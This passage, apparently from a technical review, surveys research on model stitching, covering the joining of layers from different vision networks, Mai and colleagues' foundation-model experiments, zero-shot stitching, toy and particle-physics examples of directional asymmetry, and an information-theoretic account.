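Before these layer-by-layer tests, Jones, Springer and colleagues argued in *If you’ve trained one you’ve trained them all* (2022) that robust networks of different architectures learn increasingly similar features. Their main evidence came from a modified form of CKA. According to Balogh and Jelasity, Jones, Springer and colleagues stitched robust networks only at the last feature layer and didn't measure accuracy under attack. A stitch at that layer is close to a linear probe, so it gives little evidence about the earlier layers.

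Jones (2022), in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, illustrates the modification with one network that recognizes cats by their ears and another that recognizes them by their tails. Most pictures of cats show both, so the networks' activations correlate and CKA is high. To separate the features, the team started from a picture of something else, such as a toucan, and altered it until one network's activations matched those for a cat. The result might be a toucan with a cat's tail, which the network that looks for ears would not treat as a cat.

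Across nine ImageNet architectures, CKA averaged 0.67 on ordinary photographs but was much lower on these altered images, where it rose as the networks became more robust. The 2022 paper also reports an "asymmetric overlap" between robust and ordinary networks. A modified CKA score can be asymmetric because it depends on which network's altered images one uses. This differs from the asymmetry in the stitching experiments, which concerns whether one network's late layers can work with the other's early layers.

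Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, retested the claim with four similarity measures at the last feature layer. On ImageNet, more robust networks were more similar. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the relation was consistent on altered images, but only one of the four measures showed a significant relation on ordinary ones. The networks' predictions for ordinary images agreed less, on average, as robustness increased. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final linear classification layer, which can produce different predictions from similar features, and found that retraining it could make the predictions more alike.

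Athanasiadis and colleagues returned to stitching and trained the stitch layers separately on clean and attacked images. With ordinary stitching, robust and ordinary networks again looked compatible on clean images, but the artificial-image test showed differences between them. Robust networks agreed more with each other on that test, which supports the claim that they resemble each other, at least within one architecture.

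On attacked images, two of Athanasiadis and colleagues' three ways of training the stitch layer also gave smooth curves for mixed pairs. This need not contradict the loss of robustness that Balogh and Jelasity found, because the curves show how well the hybrid's predictions matched the receiver's, not whether they were correct. A hybrid can match an ordinary receiver on an attacked image by making the same mistake. The third method, which trained the stitch layer to match the receiver's outputs, broke down on attacked images when the receiver was an ordinary ResNet-18, much as Balogh and Jelasity's stitch layers did when trained only on attacked images.

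## Large vision models trained on different data with different objectives

Most of the networks compared so far learned from the same small sets of images. Vision foundation models have much less in common. A company trains each of these large networks once, on a huge collection of images, so that others can use it for many tasks. In March 2026, Mai and colleagues published what they believe is the first systematic study of stitching such models, which they also presented at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference.

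### The four models and the main test

The study uses four models. They differ in their training images, in their training objective and in whether they learned from text.

| Model | Training data | Training objective |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | About 142 million internet images, no text | Match the output of a "teacher" network across different crops of one image |
| DINOv3 | A large collection from several domains, no text | Similar to DINOv2, with an added term that keeps the features of individual patches stable |
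| CLIP | About 400 million images with captions | Give an image and its caption similar features, and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones |
| SigLIP2 | Web images with text in many languages | Judge whether an image and a text belong together, write captions, predict hidden parts of images and match a teacher |

All four are transformers of the same size, with 24 layers. DINOv2 and CLIP divide an image 336 pixels wide into patches of 14 pixels, while SigLIP2 and DINOv3 divide one of 384 pixels into patches of 16. Both settings give a 24×24 grid, so the patch tokens of any two models line up and a stitch layer can convert them one at a time.

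Most of the experiments join DINOv2 and SigLIP2 after layer 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 or 22. The main task is to classify satellite photographs from the fMoW dataset by land use, with categories such as airfield, port and hospital. Mai and colleagues used a balanced subset with 62 categories, 14,260 training images and 1,612 test images. Since the models have no output layer for these categories, a linear classifier predicts the category from the last layer's features. On their own, DINOv2 reaches 46.7% accuracy and SigLIP2 reaches 53.5%. Because the test set is small, each accuracy has a standard error of a little over 1 percentage point.

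The default stitch layer is a two-layer network with a ReLU nonlinearity, which acts on each token separately.

### Early cuts become the difficult ones

In the 2021 experiments, the earliest cuts were so easy that even untrained sources did well. Mai and colleagues found that early cuts were harder than later ones when they trained the stitch layer by task loss matching alone. With DINOv2 as the source and SigLIP2 as the receiver, the hybrid's accuracy was 25.1% at layer 2, a penalty of 28.4 points, and rose with depth to 68.6% at layers 18 and 22. With the roles reversed, accuracy rose from 38.7% at layer 2 to 70.1% at layer 22.

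They attribute the failure at early cuts to weak gradients. Random starting points caused the same difficulty in the seed experiments. Here, up to 22 frozen layers follow the stitch layer, and the classifier's error passes back through a single pooled summary of the image, which provides little signal for training.

Direct matching, which needs no such gradients, did much better than task loss matching at layer 2 with DINOv2 as the source, reaching 49.4%. With SigLIP2 as the source, it reached only 29.9%. The proposed cause of this lower result is that the receiver's frozen layers amplify small mismatches. After direct matching, the average distance between the mapped activations and DINOv2's own was on the order of 0.001 at the cut but far larger by the last layer, especially for early cuts. The factor κ in Insulla and colleagues' bound is large when this happens.

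The amplification seems to depend on which model receives the mapped activations. When DINOv2's layers process them, direct matching gives 27 to 32% accuracy at the first three cuts and 42 to 47% at the last three. With SigLIP2's layers, accuracy stays between 45 and 51%, and early cuts are no worse than late ones.

### Matching the receiver's final features

Mai and colleagues propose final feature matching to deal with both problems. Let A(x) be the source's activations at the cut for image x, B(x) the receiver's activations there, s the stitch layer, and T the receiver's remaining layers. For M training images, the stitch layer minimizes

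> (1/M) · Σᵢ ‖T(s(A(xᵢ))) − T(B(xᵢ))‖²

Direct matching minimizes the same expression without T. Including T gives more weight to mismatches that the receiver amplifies and less to those with little effect on its output. The procedure needs no labels. The full recipe starts with final feature matching, then trains the stitch layer further on the task loss.

The table gives accuracy on fMoW in percent. The arrow points from the source to the receiver.

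| Hybrid | Stitch layer training | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2 | Direct matching | 49.4 | 48.2 | 51.0 | 48.5 | 45.3 | 48.2 |
| | Task loss matching | 25.1 | 39.4 | 52.6 | 62.3 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| | Final feature matching | 51.4 | 53.1 | 56.1 | 51.0 | 55.7 | 54.7 |
| | Final features, then task loss | 51.7 | 55.8 | 59.3 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| SigLIP2 → DINOv2 | Direct matching | 29.9 | 32.4 | 26.9 | 42.4 | 43.7 | 47.2 |
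| | Task loss matching | 38.7 | 56.7 | 58.3 | 64.4 | 70.4 | 70.1 |
| | Final feature matching | 46.4 | 47.1 | 43.3 | 47.3 | 48.8 | 50.8 |
| | Final features, then task loss | 53.8 | 53.8 | 61.9 | 69.6 | 70.4 | 72.2 |

With both stages, DINOv2 → SigLIP2 accuracy rises from 25.1% to 51.7% at layer 2 and from 68.6% to 71.8% at layer 22. The first stage improves accuracy for ten of the twelve combinations of cut and direction. Both exceptions have SigLIP2 as the source. Accuracy falls by 2.9 points at layer 6 and doesn't change at layer 18.

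The success of final feature matching at layer 2 also helps explain why task loss matching failed. Both gradients pass back through the same 22 frozen layers, so the length of the path can't be the whole explanation. Weak supervision is a more likely cause. The task loss gives the stitch layer one label per image, while final feature matching gives it a long target vector for each of the 576 patches.

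With DINOv2 as the source, training on the task loss after final feature matching adds only 0.3 points at layer 2 but 17.1 points at layer 22. The hybrid cut at layer 2 is therefore close to a copy of SigLIP2, with a penalty of 1.8 points, whereas the hybrid cut at layer 22 has also adapted to satellite images.

Before the task loss stage, DINOv2 → SigLIP2 is more accurate than the reverse at every cut. The penalties don't support Mai and colleagues' conclusion that a weaker source with a stronger receiver works better than the reverse. Averaged over the six cuts, final feature matching gives a penalty of −0.2 points with DINOv2 as the source and −0.6 with SigLIP2. DINOv2 → SigLIP2 is more accurate because the loss trains the hybrid to imitate its receiver, and SigLIP2 is the better model.

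Athanasiadis and colleagues proposed a related loss, functional latent alignment. It sums the mismatches at every layer from the cut to the receiver's second-to-last layer. Each mismatch is divided by the size of the receiver's activations at that layer. They tested the loss mainly on ResNet-18s and small images, so their experiments don't show whether matching intermediate layers would help with foundation models.

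### Linear and two-layer stitch layers

Many of the earlier penalties were measured with linear stitch layers, so a two-layer network might lower the penalty merely by being more powerful. Mai and colleagues compared the two kinds of stitch on fMoW.

| Hybrid | Stitch layer | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2 | Linear | 26.1 | 54.3 | 59.5 | 66.5 | 69.1 | 69.6 |
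| | Two-layer | 51.7 | 55.8 | 59.3 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| SigLIP2 → DINOv2 | Linear | 50.3 | 56.4 | 60.0 | 65.7 | 69.6 | 71.9 |
| | Two-layer | 53.8 | 53.8 | 61.9 | 69.6 | 70.4 | 72.2 |

The linear layer and the two-layer network differ most at layer 2 with DINOv2 as the source, where they reach 26.1% and 51.7% respectively. Everywhere else the gap is less than 4 points, and in two cases the linear layer scores higher. Two models trained on different data with different objectives can therefore be nearly as compatible through a linear map as through a nonlinear one.

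The linear layer may have reached only 26.1% at layer 2 because its training found a poor solution, rather than because no good linear map exists. The two-layer network reached a similar 25.1% without final feature matching. Training the linear layer from several starting points would help distinguish between these explanations.

A third type of stitch layer adapts one of the source's transformer layers through LoRA, a method that adds trainable low-rank matrices to frozen weights. Unlike the other two, it lets tokens exchange information. It did worse than the two-layer network in ten of the twelve combinations, by up to 7.2 points. Mai and colleagues suggest that a stitch layer that imitates the receiver imperfectly can retain useful information from the source. The result could also mean that this stitch layer is harder to train.

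### How much of the gain comes from the stitch layer

At layer 22, the DINOv2 → SigLIP2 hybrid is 18.3 points more accurate than SigLIP2 with a linear classifier. Most of that gain comes from adapting to satellite images, a task neither model had trained on. In the self-stitch control at the same cut, SigLIP2 alone rises from 53.5% to 68.9%, so 15.4 of the 18.3 points can be gained without DINOv2.

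Mai and colleagues ran the controls on three more datasets. Their iNaturalist subset has 106 species of butterflies and moths, and FGVC-Aircraft has 102 aircraft models. The third is ADE20K, where the model labels every pixel of a scene. The score there is mean intersection over union, which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions for each category divided by their combined area, averaged over categories. All the results use final feature matching followed by the task loss.

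| Dataset | Cut | DINOv2 control | SigLIP2 control | DINOv2 → SigLIP2 | SigLIP2 → DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMoW | 6 | 41.5 | 50.5 | 59.8 | 53.8 |
| fMoW | 14 | 59.7 | 62.0 | 68.0 | 69.6 |
| fMoW | 22 | 69.9 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 72.2 |
| iNaturalist | 6 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 75.9 | 86.3 |
| iNaturalist | 14 | 81.5 | 88.5 | 89.1 | 88.9 |
| iNaturalist | 22 | 91.2 | 87.3 | 92.8 | 91.9 |
| Aircraft | 6 | 37.8 | 67.9 | 77.8 | 80.7 |
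| Aircraft | 14 | 79.3 | 88.1 | 87.6 | 89.0 |
| Aircraft | 22 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 92.4 | 91.0 |
| ADE20K | 14 | 35.4 | 44.5 | 44.9 | 49.0 |
| ADE20K | 22 | 50.9 | 50.5 | 51.2 | 51.4 |

(The 59.8 for fMoW at layer 6 is doubtful, because the study's other tables give 55.8 for the same hybrid.)

In two cases on Aircraft, a hybrid scores below its receiver's control. DINOv2 → SigLIP2 scores 87.6% at layer 14, against 88.1% for the SigLIP2 control, and SigLIP2 → DINOv2 scores 91.0% at layer 22, against 91.2% for the DINOv2 control. These results contradict the paper's claim that the hybrids consistently beat the controls, by 0.7 to 5.5 points on the classification tasks. That range fits the layer 22 results if one compares each hybrid only with its receiver's control and leaves out the Aircraft shortfall.

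Both shortfalls are small enough to be due to chance on about 3,300 test images. So are some of the gains, such as the 0.4 and 0.6 points on iNaturalist at layer 14. The gains of 6.0 and 7.6 points over the better control on fMoW at layer 14 are much harder to attribute to chance.

The largest gains are at layer 6, but the controls there do worse than the same models without a stitch layer. On fMoW, the DINOv2 control reaches 41.5%, while DINOv2 alone reaches 46.7%. The SigLIP2 control is also worse than SigLIP2 alone. A wide enough two-layer network could pass the activations through unchanged and avoid this loss, so these stitch layers either trained poorly or overfitted the training images. A hybrid that beats these controls may only have been easier to train. At layer 6, DINOv2 → SigLIP2 beats SigLIP2 alone by 2.3 points, if 55.8% is the correct figure.

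Accuracy rises with depth even in the DINOv2 control, from 41.5% at layer 6 to 69.9% at layer 22, although a model's early layers are perfectly compatible with its own late layers. Much of the rise must therefore come from something other than incompatibility between the two models. One candidate is that a stitch layer near the output can adapt to a new task more easily. Mai and colleagues suggest that early layers are harder to stitch because they contain features specific to each model's pretraining, such as low-level visual features in DINOv2 and text-related ones in SigLIP2. Measured against the better control, however, DINOv2 → SigLIP2 gains 5.3 points at layer 6 (again using 55.8%), 6.0 at layer 14, 2.6 at layer 18 and 1.9 at layer 22. These differences give no sign that the two models' early layers are less compatible than their late ones.

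The study's tables include no untrained source, so they don't show how well random features would do at layer 2 or 6.

### Which predictions the hybrids get right

Mai and colleagues also counted the images that each hybrid and control classified correctly at layer 22. These counts allow a more sensitive comparison than the accuracies, because all the models were tested on the same images.

On fMoW, SigLIP2 → DINOv2 correctly classified 163 images that the DINOv2 control got wrong and misclassified 126 that the control got right, a net gain of 37 images. Two equally accurate models would differ by at least this much in about 3% of such tests. DINOv2 → SigLIP2 had a net gain of 31 images over the same control, and equally accurate models would differ by at least that much in about 4% of tests. The gains are probably real for these trained models, but the tables don't show how much results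 vary across repeated training runs.

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the 313 images that exactly one control classified correctly. Each hybrid was right on about 62% of them, compared with 52% for the better control, DINOv2. SigLIP2 → DINOv2 misclassified 40 images that both controls got right and correctly classified 47 that both got wrong, so those cases almost cancel out.

On these contested images, the hybrids usually agreed with their source. SigLIP2 → DINOv2 was right on 78% of the images that only the SigLIP2 control classified correctly, but on only 48% of those that only the DINOv2 control did. This is unsurprising because the source supplies 22 of the 24 layers. On iNaturalist, however, where the DINOv2 control is clearly better, both hybrids tended to agree with DINOv2.

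Mai and colleagues describe the overall effect as a fusion of complementary knowledge. The counts are consistent with that, but the gain at layer 22 is modest, about 2 points on fMoW over the better of two models that received the same extra training.

### CLIP works better as a receiver than as a source

The clearest difference between directions appears with CLIP. The table gives fMoW accuracy in percent, again after both stages of training.

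| Cut | CLIP control | DINOv2 control | SigLIP2 control | CLIP → DINOv2 | DINOv2 → CLIP | CLIP → SigLIP2 | SigLIP2 → CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 48.5 | 41.5 | 50.5 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 48.3 | 59.8 |
| 14 | 63.1 | 59.7 | 62.0 | 65.8 | 68.1 | 68.9 | 70.7 |
| 18 | 59.6 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 63.3 | 72.0 | 65.4 | 73.2 |
| 22 | 60.7 | 69.9 | 68.9 | 64.0 | 71.9 | 62.9 | 71.9 |

Both hybrids that end in CLIP's layers beat both of their controls at every cut, and SigLIP2 → CLIP at layer 18 has the highest fMoW accuracy in the study's tables, 73.2%. When CLIP is the source and a stronger model is the receiver, hybrids at the late cuts (layers 18 and 22) score 4.0 to 6.0 points below the receiver's control, though still above CLIP's control.

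Mai and colleagues explain this by treating the source as an encoder. A weak source may discard information that the task needs, and no receiver can recover it. If a strong source keeps the information, even a weak receiver can turn it into a good prediction. They compare this to upgrading only the feature extractor in an object detector, which improves detection.

At layer 14, CLIP's hybrids beat both controls, by 2.7 points with DINOv2 and 5.8 with SigLIP2, so CLIP's first 14 layers keep enough information for a stronger receiver. If CLIP discards something important, it probably does so between layers 14 and 18. CLIP's own control is less accurate at layers 18 and 22 than at layer 14, which fits this explanation.

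"Weak" also needs qualification. With a linear classifier alone, CLIP reaches 46.4% and DINOv2 46.7%, a difference of about five test images. CLIP's control is better than DINOv2's at layers 6 and 14 and falls behind only at the last two cuts, the same cuts where its hybrids fail. At a cut as late as layer 22, the source's quality largely determines the result in either direction.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two representations as functionally similar for a task only if stitching works well in both directions. By that standard, CLIP and DINOv2 are similar at layer 14 but not at layers 18 and 22, at least for satellite images. Testing only DINOv2 → CLIP would have missed this difference between layers.

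Mai and colleagues found that DINOv3 works poorly as a source at layer 6, where DINOv3 → SigLIP2 scores 45.0% and the SigLIP2 control scores 50.5%. At layer 22, the same hybrid scores 72.4%, 3.4 points above the better control. The problem is therefore in DINOv3's early layers, whereas with CLIP it is in the late ones. In the reverse direction at layer 6, SigLIP2 → DINOv3 reaches 58.6%.

The supplement covers five of the six possible pairs of models, in both directions and at four cuts. Of these 40 hybrids, 31 beat both controls, one ties with the better control and eight do worse than the better control. All eight have CLIP or DINOv3 as the source.

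### Stitch layers trained on general images

A stitch layer that works only on satellite photographs would be weak evidence that two models are compatible in general. Mai and colleagues therefore used final feature matching to train stitch layers on about 1.1 million general images from the collection used to train the multimodal model LLaVA-1.5. They then tested the hybrids with linear classifiers, without training the stitch layer on the task loss.

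At layer 22, this made little difference on fMoW. Accuracy was 53.8% instead of 54.7% for DINOv2 → SigLIP2, and 50.0% instead of 50.8% for the reverse. On iNaturalist, the general images left accuracy almost unchanged for DINOv2 → SigLIP2 and raised it by 2.2 points for SigLIP2 → DINOv2. The map between the two models at this depth is therefore not specific to one dataset. The test covers only a late cut, so the same may not hold at layer 2, where stitching was hardest.

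Some multimodal language models run two vision models on every image, which doubles the computing resources needed for that step. Mai and colleagues also propose using these maps to reduce that overhead with a "stitch tree", in which the vision models share their early layers and then split into separate branches. They tested this with CLIP and DINOv2 in a LLaVA-style model. Sharing 14 layers took 39% more resources than running a single vision model and kept, on average, 84% of the benefit of running both in full. Sharing 22 layers took 4.3% more and kept 45%.

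The 45% is an average of widely varying results. The tree kept about 80% of the benefit on the two parts of MME, a test of perception and reasoning, but only 12 to 38% on the three question types in VQAv2, a set of questions about the content of photographs.

### Stitching without fitting a layer to the pair

Other researchers have joined foundation models without training a stitch layer for each pair, an approach they call zero-shot stitching. It extends the method that Maiorca and his colleagues used for autoencoders, which describes each image by its similarities to reference images, or anchors. A classifier trained on one model's descriptions then classifies new images from another model's descriptions of them.

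Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, tested this on DINOv2, a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers. They compared the usual cosine similarity with a distance based on class scores. For the latter, they train a small classifier D on each model's features. They then move in a straight line from an image's features z₀ to an anchor's features z_N, in N steps, and add up the changes in the class scores:

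> distance = Σⱼ ‖D(zⱼ) − D(zⱼ₋₁)‖, for j = 1 to N

Two images are far apart by this measure if the classifier treats them differently, even if their raw features are close. No part of the procedure is specific to a pair of models, but training D for each model requires labelled images.

The table gives results averaged over the pairs of models. The retrieval score measures how reliably one can find the same image in the other model's features. It is the average of 1/rank for the correct image, so 1 is perfect.

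| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | CUB (birds) | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, cosine similarity | 90.7% | 77.5% | 54.9% | 53.1% | 38.4% |
| Accuracy, class-score distance | 95.5% | 87.4% | 50.1% | 59.5% | 59.0% |
| Retrieval, cosine similarity | 0.129 | 0.166 | 0.221 | 0.135 | 0.068 |
| Retrieval, class-score distance | 0.047 | 0.112 | 0.412 | 0.280 | 0.025 |

On CIFAR-10, the class-score distance raises accuracy to 95.5% while the retrieval score falls to 0.047. The information needed to classify an image can therefore pass between the models even though their representations of individual images hardly correspond. The same happens on CIFAR-100, for which Yu and colleagues used the 20 broad labels, and on SVHN, which has ten classes. Retrieval improves on CUB and ImageNet, probably because 200 or 1,000 class scores contain much more information about an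 individual image than ten do.

These accuracies aren't directly comparable with those of Mai and colleagues because the models here are joined only at their final features, so the receiver contributes only its classifier. The averages alone don't give the stitching penalty, which also depends on each receiver's own accuracy. They may also include models paired with themselves, since Yu and colleagues mention leaving out such pairs only for the retrieval scores.

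The evidence is mixed on whether DINOv2 is especially hard to combine with models trained on labels. Maiorca stitched four pretrained encoders to classifiers on image datasets including ImageNet and CIFAR-100, and singles out pairs of DINOv2 and a label-trained model as complex to align. His method, which uses the overall structure of the features to extend a few known matches, beat a directly fitted rotation with ten or fewer anchors. But when Yu and colleagues averaged accuracy for each model, using 500 or 1,000 anchors, DINOv2 scored highest under both distances and the ResNet-50 lowest. Having more anchors may remove the difficulty, or DINOv2's strong features may hide it.

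*Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) learns anchors from several models, then applies a classifier to a model not used to learn them. Traft (2026), in *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching*, examines whether a stitch layer can connect very low layers to very high ones. Mai and colleagues always joined their models at the same layer number, so their results don't address that case.

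## Why one direction can work while the reverse fails

Several pairs of networks have given different results depending on which network supplied the early layers. Bansal and colleagues found that sources with more training data improved a weaker receiver and that wide networks improved narrow ones, "but not vice versa". Mai and colleagues found that CLIP worked better as a receiver than as a source. A difference like this can have three causes, and the penalty alone isn't enough to identify which.

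| Cause | What goes wrong | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost information | The source's early layers have dropped something the receiver needs | A classifier trained directly on the source's activations at the cut also does badly |
| Unusable form | The information is there, but the stitch layer can't convert it into inputs that suit the receiver | The source's own late layers do well with the same activations, and so does a more flexible stitch layer |
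| Failed training | A good stitch layer exists, but the optimizer didn't find it | Another starting point or training procedure finds a better one |

The source network's own accuracy is a quick check for lost information. Its late layers receive the same activations as the stitch layer, so those activations must contain enough information to reach that accuracy. If the source network is right 90% of the time and the hybrid only 60%, lost information can't explain the gap. Low source accuracy is harder to interpret, because the activations may lack information or the source's late layers may use it poorly. A probe at the cut helps to distinguish these two cases.

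To check whether the receiver causes the failure, one can compare the hybrid with a self-stitch of the source at the same cut. If the self-stitch does clearly better, either the receiver is worse at using the activations or its stitch layer was harder to train.

Training failures are easiest to recognize in a self-stitch, where passing the activations through unchanged is already a perfect solution. They can also create a false difference between the two directions. When Mai and colleagues joined DINOv2 and SigLIP2 at layer 2, accuracy was higher with SigLIP2 as the source under task loss matching, but higher with DINOv2 as the source under direct matching.

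### A toy case with two bits

Suppose each label is a pair of random bits, so there are four equally common classes. At the cut, the strong network's activations contain both bits. The weak network's activations contain the first bit and a copy of the second that is correct 75% of the time. The late layers of both networks take the two bits as input and output the pair. Therefore the strong network is right 100% of the time and the weak one is right 75% of the time.

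When the strong network is the source, the weak network's late layers get two correct bits and the hybrid is always right. When the weak network is the source, the strong network's late layers get a second bit that is wrong a quarter of the time, and the hybrid cannot correct it.

If we now change only the weak network's late layers, so that they always output 0 for the second bit, they can produce only two of the four classes. No stitch layer can then raise their accuracy above 50%.

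| Source | Receiver | Hybrid's accuracy | Receiver's accuracy | Penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Weak, reads both bits | 100% | 75% | −25 |
| Weak | Strong | 75% | 100% | +25 |
| Strong | Weak, ignores the second bit | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The gain from the strong source disappears even though the source hasn't changed. A better source lowers the error only if the receiver's late layers respond to what makes it better.

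The altered weak network is right only 50% of the time on its own, but when it serves as the source for the strong network, the hybrid is still right 75% of the time. The penalty is still +25 points, even though the hybrid is 25 points better than its source. Comparing the hybrid with both parent networks shows that the altered network's late layers were failing to use information they received.

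A third network shows how the form of the information can matter. It stores both bits in a single channel with the value

> n = 2 × first bit + second bit

and its late layers decode n correctly, so its accuracy is 100%. A linear stitch layer can compute n from the strong network's two bits, and the penalty in that direction is zero. In reverse, suppose the strong network's late layers check whether each of their two inputs is above a threshold. The first bit is 1 whenever n is at least 2, which is easy. But as n goes from 0 to 3, the second bit goes 0, 1, 0, 1. A linear function of n crosses a threshold only once, so it gets at most three of the four values right. The hybrid's accuracy is 75%, and the penalty is again +25 points.

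The noisy source and the single-channel source have the same penalty for different reasons. A linear probe reaches 75% accuracy on the noisy source and 100% on the single-channel source. It can reach 100% because it computes a separate score for each class and can give class k the score kn − k²/2, which is highest when k equals n. A two-layer stitch could also repair the single-channel source but not the noisy one.

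### A test on particle jets

Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits*, applied this kind of test to particle physics networks when they already knew that one network's input was incomplete. The networks identify which jets, the sprays of particles from a high-energy collision, come from top quarks.

One network, ParT, is a transformer that takes in every particle in a jet. The other, Lund-ParT, has the same architecture but takes in the primary Lund plane, which lists the splittings that produced the jet, following only the more energetic branch at each one. An average background jet has 43.3 particles but only 12.6 such splittings, so the list leaves out most of the jet.

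Rai and Ganguly set each classifier's threshold so that it accepts half of the top-quark jets, then measured its background rejection. ParT's rejection is 291, meaning that it wrongly accepts one in 291 background jets, and Lund-ParT's is 136.

The stitch layer was a 128×128 matrix between frozen networks, and the researchers repeated every stitch with five seeds. The two networks split a jet into different numbers of tokens, so the stitch layer passes a single vector summarizing the whole jet. This summarizing itself causes some loss, which the self-stitch controls measure. The table gives background rejection, with some values calculated from the published fractions. The cut is how many of the six attention blocks come from the source network.

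| Cut | Lund-ParT → ParT | Lund-ParT → itself | ParT → Lund-ParT | ParT → itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 120 | 59 | 84 |
| 2 | 132 | 124 | 112 | 118 |
| 3 | 133 | 129 | 147 | 162 |
| 4 | 135 | 133 | 201 | 206 |
| 5 | 136 | 134 | 266 | 269 |

When Lund-ParT is the source, the hybrid never comes near ParT's 291. But ParT's late layers do slightly better with Lund-ParT's activations than Lund-ParT's own late layers do, so the problem is in the activations rather than the receiver. The activations lack the information needed to match ParT, as expected from Lund-ParT's incomplete input.

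In the other direction, the hybrid beats Lund-ParT alone from the third cut onwards, so the penalty is negative. At the first cut it does much worse than Lund-ParT, but ParT stitched to itself also falls to 84 there. Most of that loss comes from compressing the jet into one vector.

ParT's late layers did better than Lund-ParT's in all ten comparisons (five cuts in each direction), but the average advantage was only 8 ± 7 units of rejection and, with five seeds, wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.062). The experiment therefore establishes a difference between the sources but not between the receivers.

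Rai and Ganguly then gave Lund-ParT the full tree of splittings. Its rejection rose to 248, which closed 72% of the gap to ParT. This supports the diagnosis of lost information, but the new network still relied mostly on the primary branch. Removing twelve of the added splittings reduced its rejection by a fifth, while removing twelve primary ones eliminated almost all of it. Rai and Ganguly conclude that the added splittings mainly helped the network learn a good representation.

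The asymmetry also depends on the measure of performance. AUC, the probability that a random top-quark jet scores higher than a random background jet, stayed between 97.7% and 100.7% of the receiver's own value in every condition, so by that measure both directions show almost no penalty.

### Stitching every layer to every other layer

In most of the experiments so far, both networks were cut at the same depth. Csiszárik and colleagues tried stitching across layers in 2021 with two ResNet-20s, as a sanity check. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, also stitched layers at different depths and found an asymmetry that depends more on depth than on which network is better.

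The 2023 study used 16 small ResNets with 10 to 18 layers. Each had four stages of one or two residual blocks and was over 90% accurate on CIFAR-10. Hernandez and colleagues stitched all 256 ordered pairs, including each architecture with itself, and joined every block of the source to every block of the receiver. Where the two blocks' grids differed in size, the stitch layer shrank the source's grid with a strided convolution or enlarged it by copying each value. They trained each stitch layer on the labels for four epochs.

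They expected each source layer to work well at one matching position in the receiver, or a few neighbouring ones, which would give a diagonal line of high accuracy on a grid of source layers against receiver layers. Instead, they found a filled triangle. If the source is cut after block i of I and the receiver after block j of J, the hybrid's accuracy was high, near 90%, whenever

> i/I ≥ j/J

For example, activations from near the end of one ResNet-18 worked when fed in near the start of another, which then processed them almost from the beginning, but early activations fed into late layers didn't work. The same pattern appeared when stitching ResNet-18 into ResNet-34 and ResNet-34 into ResNet-18, so the result depends on the relative depth of the two cuts rather than their layer numbers.

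When the source or the receiver was untrained, accuracy was low except at the corners of the grid, where the untrained network supplied only a few layers. The stitch layers were therefore not powerful enough to learn the task alone.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that networks might preserve nearly all the detail in an image throughout, contrary to the usual view, or might discard everything except the class, in which case the stitch layer only has to pass the class on. The direction that worked also has an advantage in resizing, because enlarging a grid by copying loses no information, while shrinking one loses some.

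Their other explanation is that the stitch layer "hacks" the receiver. It might produce activations very unlike the receiver's own that still lead to the right answer, much as an adversarial example leads to a wrong one. Balogh and Jelasity later argued that training the stitch layer on the task can be very misleading for related reasons.

To test the hacking explanation, Hernandez and colleagues trained a second set of stitch layers to reproduce the receiver's own activations, then measured both sets' squared error against those activations. If the original stitch layers were hacking the receiver, their error should be many orders of magnitude larger than that of the second set. Averaged over all pairs of layers, it was about 1.7, 2.4 and 2.8 times as large in three of the four sets of results, and about 1,000 times as large in the fourth. The researchers considered this inconclusive.

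A larger ratio might not have settled the question either. The second set was trained to minimize squared error, so it should have the lower error anyway, and a large error may lie in directions that the receiver's late layers ignore. The second set also had poor task accuracy, even after 30 epochs. In another test, the team used stitch layers to turn activations back into images. The images lost detail as the source layer got deeper, but showed no clear sign of hacking.

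Neither explanation accounts well for the failure in the other direction. Lost information is an unlikely cause, because an early layer contains at least as much information about the image as the later layers computed from it. The cause may instead be that the hybrid has too few trained layers. It uses a fraction i/I of the source and a fraction 1 − j/J of the receiver, which add up to at least one whole network exactly when i/I ≥ j/J, the condition for the triangle. Outside the triangle, the hybrid skips some of the processing, and a nearly linear stitch layer can't make up for the missing nonlinear layers, so the information reaches the receiver in a form it can't use.

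Traft's results fit this account. With nonlinear stitch layers, he could join very low layers to very high ones, and a hybrid of the lower layers of a ResNet-50 and the upper layers of a Swin-Tiny transformer came close to the original networks' accuracy on ImageNet. Such a stitch layer can do some of the skipped processing itself, so its success is weaker evidence that the two layers were already similar.

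### Stitching as a measure of information

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, from January 2026, relates the direction of stitching to conditional mutual information. This quantity measures how much one variable reveals about the label when another is already known. The paper's ideal case is

> I(receiver's activations; label | source's activations) = 0

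which means that the source's activations already contain everything the receiver's activations reveal about the label. The condition is directional. In the toy case, the weak network's activations add nothing to the strong network's, but the strong network's add 0.81 bits to the weak network's.

The paper claims that the condition holds exactly when some stitch layer gives the hybrid the same cross-entropy as the receiver. This equivalence requires that stitch layers can be arbitrarily complex and that the late layers make the best possible predictions from the receiver's own activations. The single-channel network shows what can happen when the stitch layer is limited. The weak network violates the requirement on late layers because it ignores the second bit.

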